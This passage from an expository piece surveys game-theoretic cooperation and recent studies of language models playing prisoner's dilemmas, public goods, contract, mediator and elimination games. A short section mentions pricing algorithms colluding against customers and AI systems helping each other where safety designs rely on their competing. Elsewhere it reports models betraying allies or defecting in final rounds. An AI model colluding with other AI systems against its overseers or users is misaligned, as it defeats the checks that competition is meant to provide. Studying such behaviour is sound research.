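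Small changes to the rule restore cooperation. If the organiser tosses a coin after each round and replaces a player only on heads, four players can sustain splitting when δ is at least 0.86. If she replaces only players who have stolen, those who split face no risk of removal, so the ordinary threshold of 0.75 applies.

Whether players can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs as well as the exclusion rule. In a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, cooperation requires a discount factor of only one-third. Replacing one player at random each round raises this threshold to 0.44, so patient players can still cooperate.

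Under random replacement, players in split-or-steal can still cooperate in one way, by drawing lots before each round and letting the winner steal while the others split. The designer can prevent this by making stealing strictly dominant, for instance by letting several stealers share half the pot.

### Solving the example game

The example game has two votes and a fixed end, so its solution depends on how people vote and what the finalists do. If all four players contribute in both rounds, the pot reaches 140. Nobody stands out as a target, so each player has a 50% chance of reaching the final. If the finalists split the pot, each player's expected payoff is 35, from a 50% chance of 70. If both steal, everyone gets 0.

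Now suppose one player keeps her points throughout while the others contribute. If votes are random, she gets 10 points in the first round and has a three-in-four chance of another 10 in the second. She also has an even chance of reaching the final, where the pot would be 100 and her half would be 50. In total she expects

10 + 7.5 + 25 = 42.5.

If the others vote her out at once, she leaves with 10. If everyone keeps, each gets 10 and has a three-in-four chance of another 10, which comes to 17.5. The table adds a version in which two stealers each get 40 per cent of the pot:

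| | Finalists split | Both steal and get nothing | Both steal and get 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 35 | 0 | 28 |
| One keeper, random votes | 42.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| One keeper, voted out at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone keeps | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The totals agree with the rules. Four times 35 is the full pot of 140, four times 28 is 80 per cent of the pot, and four times 17.5 is the 70 points the players receive if they all keep.

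When votes are random, a player who expects an equal share of the pot or less never gains on average by contributing. Her first 10 points add 20 to the pot. She has an even chance of reaching the final, where she gets half the pot, so she recovers 5 points on average. In the second round, she recovers an average of 6.67. An ordinary public goods game in which the organiser divides the pot equally gives the same returns.

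A player who expects to steal the whole pot from a splitter in the final can still profit by contributing. In the second round, she has a two-in-three chance of reaching the final, so contributing 10 points returns 13.3 on average. Contributing in that round is profitable if she expects to take more than three-quarters of the pot in the final.

Votes against keepers can make contributing the better choice for everyone else. When the finalists split, a player gets 35 points from contributing. Keeping gives her 10 if the others vote out keepers at once and 42.5 if they vote at random. Contributing is better if she thinks the chance that they will vote out keepers at once is more than 23 per cent.

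This assumes that the finalists do not destroy the pot. Selfish finalists can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide who takes it all. Each then expects 70, so contributing is again worth 35. If the players expect both finalists to steal, the pot is worthless and they should keep their points from the start.

Giving two stealers 40 per cent each removes this problem. Stealing now strictly dominates, because a finalist who meets a stealer gets 56 points by stealing and nothing by splitting. Two selfish finalists both steal, but each still gets 56 points. Contributing is therefore worth 28 points at the start, compared with 10 for a keeper who leaves at the first vote. The milder penalty makes earlier cooperation worthwhile, although it makes splitting in the final less attractive.

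In a plain repeated game, raising P above S has the opposite effect, because players can no longer use the last choice to reward good behaviour. In the example game, they can instead reward it through the vote, which decides who reaches the final. The stealers' share can be lower than 40 per cent. Any share above one-seventh makes contributing throughout better than leaving at once with 10 points, and any share above one-quarter also leaves each player better off on average than if everyone had kept.

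The threat to vote out keepers can fail because two contributors may do better by voting out another contributor first. Suppose one of the four players keeps in the first round, and everyone expects her to be voted out next. She then has no reason to contribute in the second round. Two of the contributors could join her in voting out the third, and then remove her at the second vote. The pot would be only 100, but both would be sure of reaching the final, where 40 per cent is worth 40 points. If they removed the keeper first, the pot would be 120, but each would have a two-in-three chance of 48 points, an expected value of 32 points.

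A known defector is useful to selfish voters because they can remove her at the next vote instead of one of themselves. The players can eliminate this advantage by basing each vote only on that round's contributions. The defector then has a reason to contribute in the second round if she stays, and the others expect 32 points whichever player leaves first. They have no positive reason to punish her, but they lose nothing by doing so.

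### The "AI Hunger Games"

In 2013, the education website Brilliant.org ran a programming contest whose payoffs seemed to rule out cooperation. Entrants submitted programs, and in each round every program met every other one and chose to hunt or slack. The forum thread *[LINK] EdTech startup hosts AI Hunger Games (cash prize $1k)* gives the payoffs in units of food:

| | Partner hunts | Partner slacks |
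|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **Player slacks** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each program started with 300(P − 1) units of food, where P is the number of players, and starved at zero. The game could end at random after many rounds, and the surviving program with the most food won. If everyone slacked from the start, each program would lose 2(P − 1) units a round and all of them would starve in round 150.

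A commenter in the thread argued that a program gains nothing by matching its partner's move. One round in which both hunt and one in which both slack give it a total of 0 − 2 = −2. One round in which it hunts alone and one in which it slacks alone give it −3 + 1 = −2. Slacking earns one unit more than hunting whatever the partner does, so knowing the partner's move in advance doesn't help.

The arithmetic is right, but it also holds in many dilemmas where repetition supports cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who each prefer the other's cap and can either keep their own or give it away. In such *exchange games*, P + R always equals T + S, as it does in the contest. The example game with random votes and splitting finalists also has this property, since keeping throughout gains a player 7.5 points whatever the others do.

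With the contest's payoffs, the threshold for δ in an open-ended game between two players is only one-third. Matching a partner's move is meant to give that partner a reason to hunt in later rounds, but the commenter's calculation covers only the current round. Programs in the contest couldn't play tit-for-tat because they lacked the necessary information. The organisers changed the order of the players each round and showed each program only the others' *reputations*, meaning the fraction of past meetings in which they had hunted.

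Hunting could therefore pay only by raising a program's reputation. Suppose that for each percentage point of reputation, other programs become b percentage points more likely to hunt with it. After t rounds with a constant number of players, a program has made t(P − 1) choices, so one extra hunt raises its reputation by 1/(t(P − 1)). It then meets P − 1 partners, and each hunt by a partner is worth 3 units to it. The extra hunt therefore earns it about

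3b/t

in the next round, whatever the number of players. The hunt cost one unit. If b is 1, a hunt in round 100 pays for itself by about round 140. If b is 0.1, it takes until about round 2,800, and if nobody responds to reputation, it never does. Early hunts are worth more than late ones, as the commenter also noted.

Other participants in the thread proposed hunting with every player whose reputation is at least as high as one's own, which makes the response to slacking much stronger. Suppose everyone follows this rule and has always hunted. A program that slacks once gains one unit. In the next round, it hunts with everyone else while they slack with it, so it loses 3(P − 1) units. Each of the others now has one slack on record too, so all reputations are equal and hunting resumes. Each punisher gains a unit by slacking, so it has an incentive to carry out the threat. The original commenter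 conceded that this was an equilibrium, but doubted that the rule would win in practice because it needs many players to use it.

The results suggest that reputation did matter. *Surviving in a Hungry Tribe With Game Theory!* (2013), a blog post by the entrant who came ninth, reports that 440 teams entered and 45 survived. Most survivors finished with reputations between 0.5 and 0.6. The blogger reasoned that players with reputations below 0.2 would slack and that those above 0.9 were easy to exploit, so the blogger's program never hunted with either group. It hunted more often when its own reputation fell below 0.5.

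These figures are evidence against the claim that a program should always slack, since a program that always slacked would have had a reputation of 0. They do not show that a middling reputation caused survival, because the post does not include reputations for the 395 teams that starved.

By contrast, *Pyevolve-based Genetic Survivor Bot*, by the entrant STRML, describes a program that evolved in simulation never to hunt. It evolved over 500 generations against ten fixed opponents, with success measured by its final rank, and on average came second or better. Judging by their names, about half of the opponents ignored reputation: one always hunted, one always slacked, one alternated and two chose at random. The two results are compatible because the value of a reputation depends on whether other players respond to it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that constant defection is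 best in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the other strategies ignore history.

The contest also offered a group bonus. Before each round, the organisers announced a random number m, and every player received 2(P − 1) units if the total number of hunts reached it. With 440 players, when the group was known to be one hunt short, a program could give up one unit to hunt and receive 878. But if m was equally likely to be any number in its range, a single hunt raised a program's expected bonus by only about 2/P units, or less than 0.005. There was therefore little reason to hunt for the bonus unless the expected total was close to m.

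STRML objected that the bonus could not help anyone win, because everybody received the same amount. The bonus did leave the gaps between players unchanged, but it also kept weak players from starving. Another commenter pointed out that this gave players near the bottom a reason to want it, while the leaders did better if their rivals died. The bonus could therefore help a program that aimed to survive but harm one that aimed to come first.

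Ranking also weakens the reputation-matching equilibrium. If all 440 programs always hunt, they tie, and each has a 1 in 440 chance of first place. A program that slacks once wins outright if the game ends after that round. If only first place counts, slacking is therefore better whenever the chance that the game ends is above 1 in 440, or about 0.23 per cent, even though the program loses 1,317 units of food if the game continues.

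### Payments from outside the game

So far the designer has controlled all the payoffs. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can only promise to pay players when certain outcomes occur, and cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. The players believe the promise, and the only other assumption about how they reason is that they avoid dominated actions.

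An outsider can sometimes change behaviour by promising payments that it never has to make. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and the second agent 10 if both choose slow. Choosing fast is now dominant for the first agent and choosing slow is dominant for the second, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

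Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest cost to an outsider of producing an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone. An equilibrium costs nothing because no player can gain this way. Joint cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma costs T − R for each player. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game that is 4 points in total, the same amount the two players together gain by moving from joint defection to joint cooperation. In split-or-steal with a pot of 100, each finalist would gain 50 by stealing from a splitter, so making both split costs the outsider 100 on top of the pot.

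A careless promise to reward joint cooperation can produce exploitation instead. Suppose an outsider offers Row alone an extra 51 points if both finalists split. If Column splits, Row now gets 101 by splitting and 100 by stealing. If Column steals, Row gets nothing either way. Splitting is therefore weakly dominant for Row, but Column still does best by stealing. Column takes the whole pot, and the outsider pays nothing.

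An outsider can also make cooperation unprofitable by promising payments, but keeping the payments small is harder in a repeated game. A promise of 5 extra points to a lone defector raises T from 5 to 10, and two patient players can take turns collecting it. They then average 5 points each per round instead of 3, and the outsider pays 5 points every round. A promise of 2 points to each player when both defect raises P to 3, which removes the joint gain from cooperating. But the promise also leads both players to defect, so the outsider has to pay them.

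Testers should therefore look for payments that their payoff table leaves out, such as a prize for the highest total or an agreement to share winnings after the game. The rules of the Hunger Games contest disqualified entrants who colluded through outside agreements, for example by submitting 99 programs to help a hundredth win. They did allow programs to recognise each other by signals within the game and then cooperate.

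### Whether such a game still tests cooperation

A game in which cooperation produces no joint gain may test only whether the players understand it. A low rate of cooperation in such a game is little evidence of how the players would treat a common interest.

Such a game is still useful as a control. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion. According to *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, he paid some subjects by rank, with $0.95 for the lowest contributor, $0.87 for the next lowest, and so on. Contributions could not raise the group's total, and Andreoni attributed them to confusion. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free-riding but chose to be kind. This estimate is open to doubt because a contribution still helped other group members, so a generous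 subject might have made one knowingly.

A game without a joint gain can also test for cooperation that outsiders do not want. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of pricing algorithms that collude when customers would benefit from competition. They add that some approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems competing with each other. A tester may want to know why two agents help each other when the payoffs give them no reason to.

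The objection fails when cooperation is unprofitable only for the individual. In four-player split-or-steal with random replacement, the players collect the whole pot if they all split and lose it if two or more steal. The design leaves no selfish reason to split in any round, so a player who splits anyway must have some other motive or have misunderstood the rules. The tester can check for misunderstanding by asking her what she would earn by stealing.

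Stealing is harder to interpret in this version, because any player who cares only about points would do it. The tester can learn more by running a second version that removes stealers instead of random players, with δ above 0.75. If a player steals in the first version but splits in the second, she probably split to protect her future earnings. If she steals in both, she is either impatient or does not expect the others to split.

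A player can betray another even when cooperation produces no joint gain. In a constant-sum game, she can promise to cooperate, receive her opponent's cooperation and then defect. The group's total payoff does not change, but she has broken her word to someone who relied on it.

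## How language models respond to payoffs and rules

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the thresholds for cooperation worked out so far, because they are ratios of differences between payoffs. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection still dominates in a single round, and the grim-trigger threshold for δ is still 20/40, or 0.5. A player who cares only about points should therefore play both versions the same way. Language models play them differently, which makes it harder to interpret experiments in which researchers changed the incentives themselves.

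### Multiplying every payoff

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had each of five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and gives the outcomes as penalties, so lower numbers are better. In each round, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They used prompts in five languages and told each player in one line that it was either cooperative or selfish. Each model played 2,000 games.

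The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was when the prompt described players as cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22 | +21 |
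| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91 | −68 |

Ten averages will vary somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to check whether chance could explain the differences. The shuffled data almost never produced ranges as wide as the real ones. Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT also cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation because some of the changes cancel out.

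In the guilt model of Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues, larger payoffs increase greed but leave guilt, the player's reluctance to defect, unchanged. The player should therefore defect more as the stakes rise, but Grok and GPT defected less at higher stakes.

Strangely, at the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, possibly because they misread the penalties as rewards. Under that reading, cooperating would earn 10 instead of 6 against a defector, and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. A selfish player would therefore cooperate whatever the other player did, although both players would earn more if both defected. The misread payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with the labels "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

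Han and colleagues checked that their software recorded choices and penalties correctly, but that doesn't show the models understood the game. They suggest other causes for the effect of scale, including that models may process numbers below 1 differently and that the story and persona stay the same while the penalties change. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The Arabic and Chinese prompts were confusing because they listed penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward. That mistake can't explain the whole effect, since four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

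*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by much the same team, multiplied the same penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. Overall, defection was most common at the smallest scale, but Mistral Large defected more as the penalties grew. The researchers suspected that Claude had tried to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. The paper is confusing on this point because it introduces the numbers as payoffs and later counts them as penalties.

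A cooperation rate measured with one payoff table may be a poor guide to how a model plays the same game with payoffs in other units. Testers can check this by running the game at two or more payoff scales. They should also ask the model what it would earn in each cell, because a model that has the payoffs backwards will cooperate and defect in the wrong places.

### Changing what a contribution earns

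Changing the multiplier in a public goods game does alter the incentives. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* also had groups of three models play such a game for ten rounds, with the length announced in advance. Each player could contribute 10 points or keep them, and the researchers used three multipliers:

| Multiplier | Contributor's net loss | Gain to the other two together |
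|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.33 | 7.33 |
| 2.0 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 2.9 | 0.33 | 19.33 |

Keeping the points is the dominant choice in all three versions, but all three models, like people, contributed more when the multiplier was higher. This was true in both languages and in most rounds.

A higher multiplier both lowers the contributor's loss and raises the others' gain, so it isn't clear which change the models were responding to. A tester could fix the loss at 3 points and vary only what the others receive. If contributions still rose as the others received more, the others' gain would be the more likely reason.

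Contributions began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and declined over the ten rounds, faster in Vietnamese than in English. The language difference is based on only six to ten runs per condition, so it needs replication. Persona instructions had a much larger effect. Models that the prompt called selfish contributed about 2 per cent of the time or less, so a tester who adds such an instruction may mostly be measuring whether the model follows it.

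### A single round, with and without a story

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several rules that could lead selfish players to cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points, and tested the rules in four games:

- A prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S at 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- The three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 from the first section.
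- A *trust game*, in which one player chooses whether to invest and the other whether to share. If they invest and share, each gets 10. If the second player keeps the returns, she gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the first doesn't invest and the second wouldn't have shared, each gets 4.
- A *traveler's dilemma*, in which two players each claim between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays the lower one $2.

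The last two games require players to think about each other's reasoning. In the trust game, only the second player has a dominant action, and the first has to predict it. In the traveler's dilemma, players who both claim $5 get $5 each, but a player who claims $4 against $5 gets $6. If both expect the other to claim $4, each has a reason to claim $3, and the same reasoning leads both to claim $2.

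The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They ran every match-up three times under each rule and collected more than 50,000 decisions in all.

When the models played a single round with no added rule, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, which was the right choice given their instructions. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time. It sometimes identified the dominant action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so some of its cooperation was a mistake rather than a sign of concern for others.

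Models cooperate much more when the same kind of choice appears in a story. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly. The scenario describes the outcomes in words, without numbers. Across all the models, both players cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Five models appear in both studies:

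| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma stories | Cooperation in one-round games for points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | About half, less in public goods |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | Almost none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | Almost none |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | Almost none |

Tewolde and colleagues also told the models to pursue their own points, so the studies differ in more than the story. But when Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of context directly, by removing the stories and leaving only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time.

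In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of choices that were best for the group by about 11 percentage points on average. The share changed by 15 to 30 points for several models, including those in the GPT-5 family, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

A story can also introduce concerns that the payoffs leave out. A model may reject an arms race because it would endanger civilians, who aren't players in the game. A model with such concerns may not face a dilemma even if the payoffs form one, as Dawes argued about people. A test that uses a story therefore shows how a model handles the situation in that story, but the results may not carry over to a game played for points.

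The scenarios also have a weakness, because GPT-5.1 wrote them, decided which were good enough to keep, and was one of the models tested. Two people independently sorted 30 of them by type of game and agreed on 26, which is some evidence that readers can recognise the game in a story.

### Keeping or changing partners

To see whether added rules would produce cooperation, Tewolde and colleagues scored each outcome on a scale where 0 per cent is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The first column of results averages over all the models. The second estimates what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more:

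| Rule | Average over all models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners each round, with their records shown | 32% | – |
| The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 23% | – |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and players could see the last three rounds. This δ was high enough to support cooperation in all four games, since the highest grim-trigger threshold is 0.625, for the second player in the trust game. Keeping the same partner raised scores considerably. When partners changed every round, more than half of that gain disappeared in the version with simple records, although players could still see how each new partner had behaved.

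In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before anyone had a record, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut at least half the time. They then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. When partners change, a few early defections can spread this way through the whole group. Models also cooperated less with someone who had just cooperated than with someone who had no record.

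Simple records also make punishment look like greed. If a player defects against a known defector, her next partner may see only that she defected. Adding information about her earlier partners should solve this problem, but it lowered the score slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds helped when partners changed, so the models may have had difficulty using long histories.

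The researchers also tested three values of δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. The value made little difference when players kept the same partner. All three values lie above both thresholds for that game, 0.5 and 0.67, so this result doesn't mean that the models ignore the future. A better test would include a δ of 0.3, at which defection is the best choice. When partners changed, the models cooperated more at lower values of δ, the opposite of what would be expected from the incentives.

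The last column of the table describes a different population from the first. The researchers started with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those that scored above average. With no added rule, this removed the models that sometimes cooperated. In repeated games, it removed the models that played badly, and the survivors almost always cooperated with each other. Competition for points can therefore destroy or strengthen cooperation, depending on the rules.

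### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs by making players pay one another. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, the original payoffs are these:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
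|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now strictly dominates, although the total in each cell is the same as before. In general, the payment has to exceed greed (T − R), so that exploiting a cooperator brings no gain, and fear (P − S), so that cooperating with a defector is better than defecting. Both are 1 point here.

The same method works in split-or-steal. With a pot of 140 points, the finalists could agree that a lone stealer must give the splitter 80. The stealer would then keep 60, less than the 70 each would get if both split, and the splitter would get 80 instead of nothing.

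A mediator adds a new choice and leaves the original payoffs alone. Each player can either act for herself or let the mediator act for her. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, but will defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
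| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating earns more than defecting if the other player also delegates, and the same otherwise, so it weakly dominates defecting. It strictly dominates cooperating directly. But both players defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by delegating alone.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators and sufficiently long repetition can each support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof doesn't rule out bad equilibria, so it doesn't show which rule will work best in practice.

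In the experiment, the models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each model proposed a rule, and the players then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, so one good proposal was often enough. The players then decided whether to accept the winning contract or use the winning mediator. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write, and most models succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

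Contracts did better than mediators in the mixed population mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even after a good proposal had won. Once these models became rare, the two rules performed equally well.

A contract can produce cooperation and still divide the gains unevenly. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114 per cent on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 56 per cent. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A tester who reported only the group's total would miss this difference.

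Cobben and colleagues got different results when they added similar rules to their scenarios. A mediator raised the share of choices that were best for the group by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. The names are misleading because their mediator privately recommended an action to each player, and the basic contract fixed certain actions without transferring payments. They also supplied these arrangements in the prompt, whereas the models in *CoopEval* negotiated their own.

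Some agreements made outcomes worse. In chicken, a player whose opponent swerves does best by going straight, and models often did so after reading that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts, and to 26 per cent when players could exchange non-binding messages. A tester should therefore check that an agreement gives each player a reason to keep their side of it.

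### Strategies for large groups

In these experiments, models made a choice in every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had models write a complete strategy in advance and then turn it into a computer program, which let them run groups of up to 256 players. They prompted the models for either "collective" strategies, meant to benefit the group, or "selfish" ones. For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies.

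In the public goods game, the multiplier was 2. In the *collective risk dilemma*, everyone received 2 points only if at least half the group contributed 1 point each. In the third game, players harvested from a shared stock that could run out. Every game lasted 20 rounds. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not single out a defector for punishment.

The same instructions produced different strategies from different models. In the public goods game, groups of only Gemini's selfish strategies earned a good share of the possible total, because these strategies often cooperated before the last round. Groups of only GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the minimum. In the shared-stock game, Gemini's collective strategies did well in groups of four but reached only about half the possible score in groups of 64.

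The researchers then simulated 512 users who could switch to a different model or attitude after seeing that someone else had earned more. After 2,000 generations of this copying, group size made a large difference:

| | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: share of possible gain | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
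| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users did better in small groups because some of those groups contained only collective users, who could earn enough to make others copy them. A group of 64 nearly always includes some selfish players, who benefit from everyone else's contributions.

Because the multiplier stayed at 2, the return on each contributed point also fell, from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. The decline in the public goods game therefore reflects both the larger number of players and the lower return. A multiplier of 32 in groups of 64 would have kept the return at 0.5.

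The results also depend on how strongly users favour success when they copy one another. In the simulation, a user compared her earnings with those of one randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user if he had earned much more. Han and colleagues point out that multiplying the payoffs has the same effect as making users more responsive to differences, so the size of the payoffs can matter even when every player understands the game perfectly. Willis and colleagues addressed this by putting all earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. They also varied how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, and found that larger groups remained riskier.

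### Do more capable models cooperate less?

Several results suggest that better reasoning reduces cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that, in a public goods game where players could punish free-riders, models trained to reason step by step became free-riders. In *CoopEval*, the older GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated in a single round. But Gemini without reasoning and Qwen also defected, so explicit reasoning isn't necessary for defection in newer models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that non-reasoning models may now learn from text that reasoning models produced.

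Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found no single trend in cooperation. The games included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

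Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the two small Haiku models. Cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive generations of Google's Flash models. Affonso reports the opposite trend for OpenAI, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison mixes age with size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Cooperation also fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3 to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent, but the later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

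Results from Cobben and colleagues also show no clear link between capability and cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma stories, the small Llama 3.2 3B cooperated 77 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 9 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time.

Differences in the instructions probably explain part of the disagreement. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own points in a single round, a more capable model should defect more reliably, because defecting earns the most points. Under a contract or with a mediator, the correct solution is usually to cooperate, and here GPT-4o had the lowest scores of the six models. The newer models in *CoopEval* could therefore be pursuing the same goal when they defect almost always in one setting and cooperate in another. If the prompt gives no such goal, the result depends more on the values the developer trained into the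 model, which don't necessarily change as models become more capable.

A model's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent after a defection, so its overall rate would be much lower against opponents that always defect. The number of trials varied from 56 to 616 per model, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

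The last round helps distinguish models with similar overall cooperation rates. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in round 10, when defecting would have earned it more points and could no longer bring retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and then never in round 10. If it behaved the same way in the example game, it would often contribute while the others could still vote it out, and then steal the pot.

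## Elimination games between language models

A repeated prisoner's dilemma has no vote, so it cannot test how a model treats allies it could help remove. Several developers have therefore had language models play games like *Survivor*, in which players talk, form alliances and vote each other out. A broken alliance in such a game means little by itself, because the rules may leave a player no other way to win.

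### Agent Island

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, had 49 language models compete in 999 games. Each game draws seven different models at random and gives them anonymous names. The first five rounds follow the same steps:

1. Each remaining player, in random order, picks another for a private conversation.
2. Each player gives a speech to the group about why it should stay.
3. Each player votes privately against one other and writes down its reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and a random draw settles ties.
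4. All seven players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

Two players then remain. They each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

Only the winner scores, so cooperation cannot raise the seven players' total payoff, although two allies can help each other until they meet in the final. Murphy calls the game low-stakes because the models receive no explicit reward for winning, and warns that they might behave differently if the stakes were higher.

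GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, when an average player would win one in seven. Murphy gives each model a skill score proportional to its chance of winning. GPT-5.5 scored 5.64, GPT-5.2 scored 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 2.86. The order of second and third place is uncertain, because the probability that GPT-5.2 is stronger than GPT-5.3 Codex is only about 66 per cent.

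A model could win by keeping its promises, by breaking one at the right moment or by giving better speeches. The score is the same in each case, so the ranking does not show which models cooperate.

### How a jury makes betrayal costly

The jury gives a player who cares only about winning a reason to keep her promises, even when breaking them would help her reach the final. To win, she will need three of the jury's five votes, and she may have helped to eliminate the jurors. Murphy argues that aggressive play is therefore risky, but does not measure the risk.

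A simple model gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose that jurors whom one finalist has betrayed always vote against her, and that every other juror is equally likely to choose either finalist. If her opponent has betrayed nobody, her chances are these:

| Jurors she has betrayed | Her chance of winning the final |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 or more | 0% |

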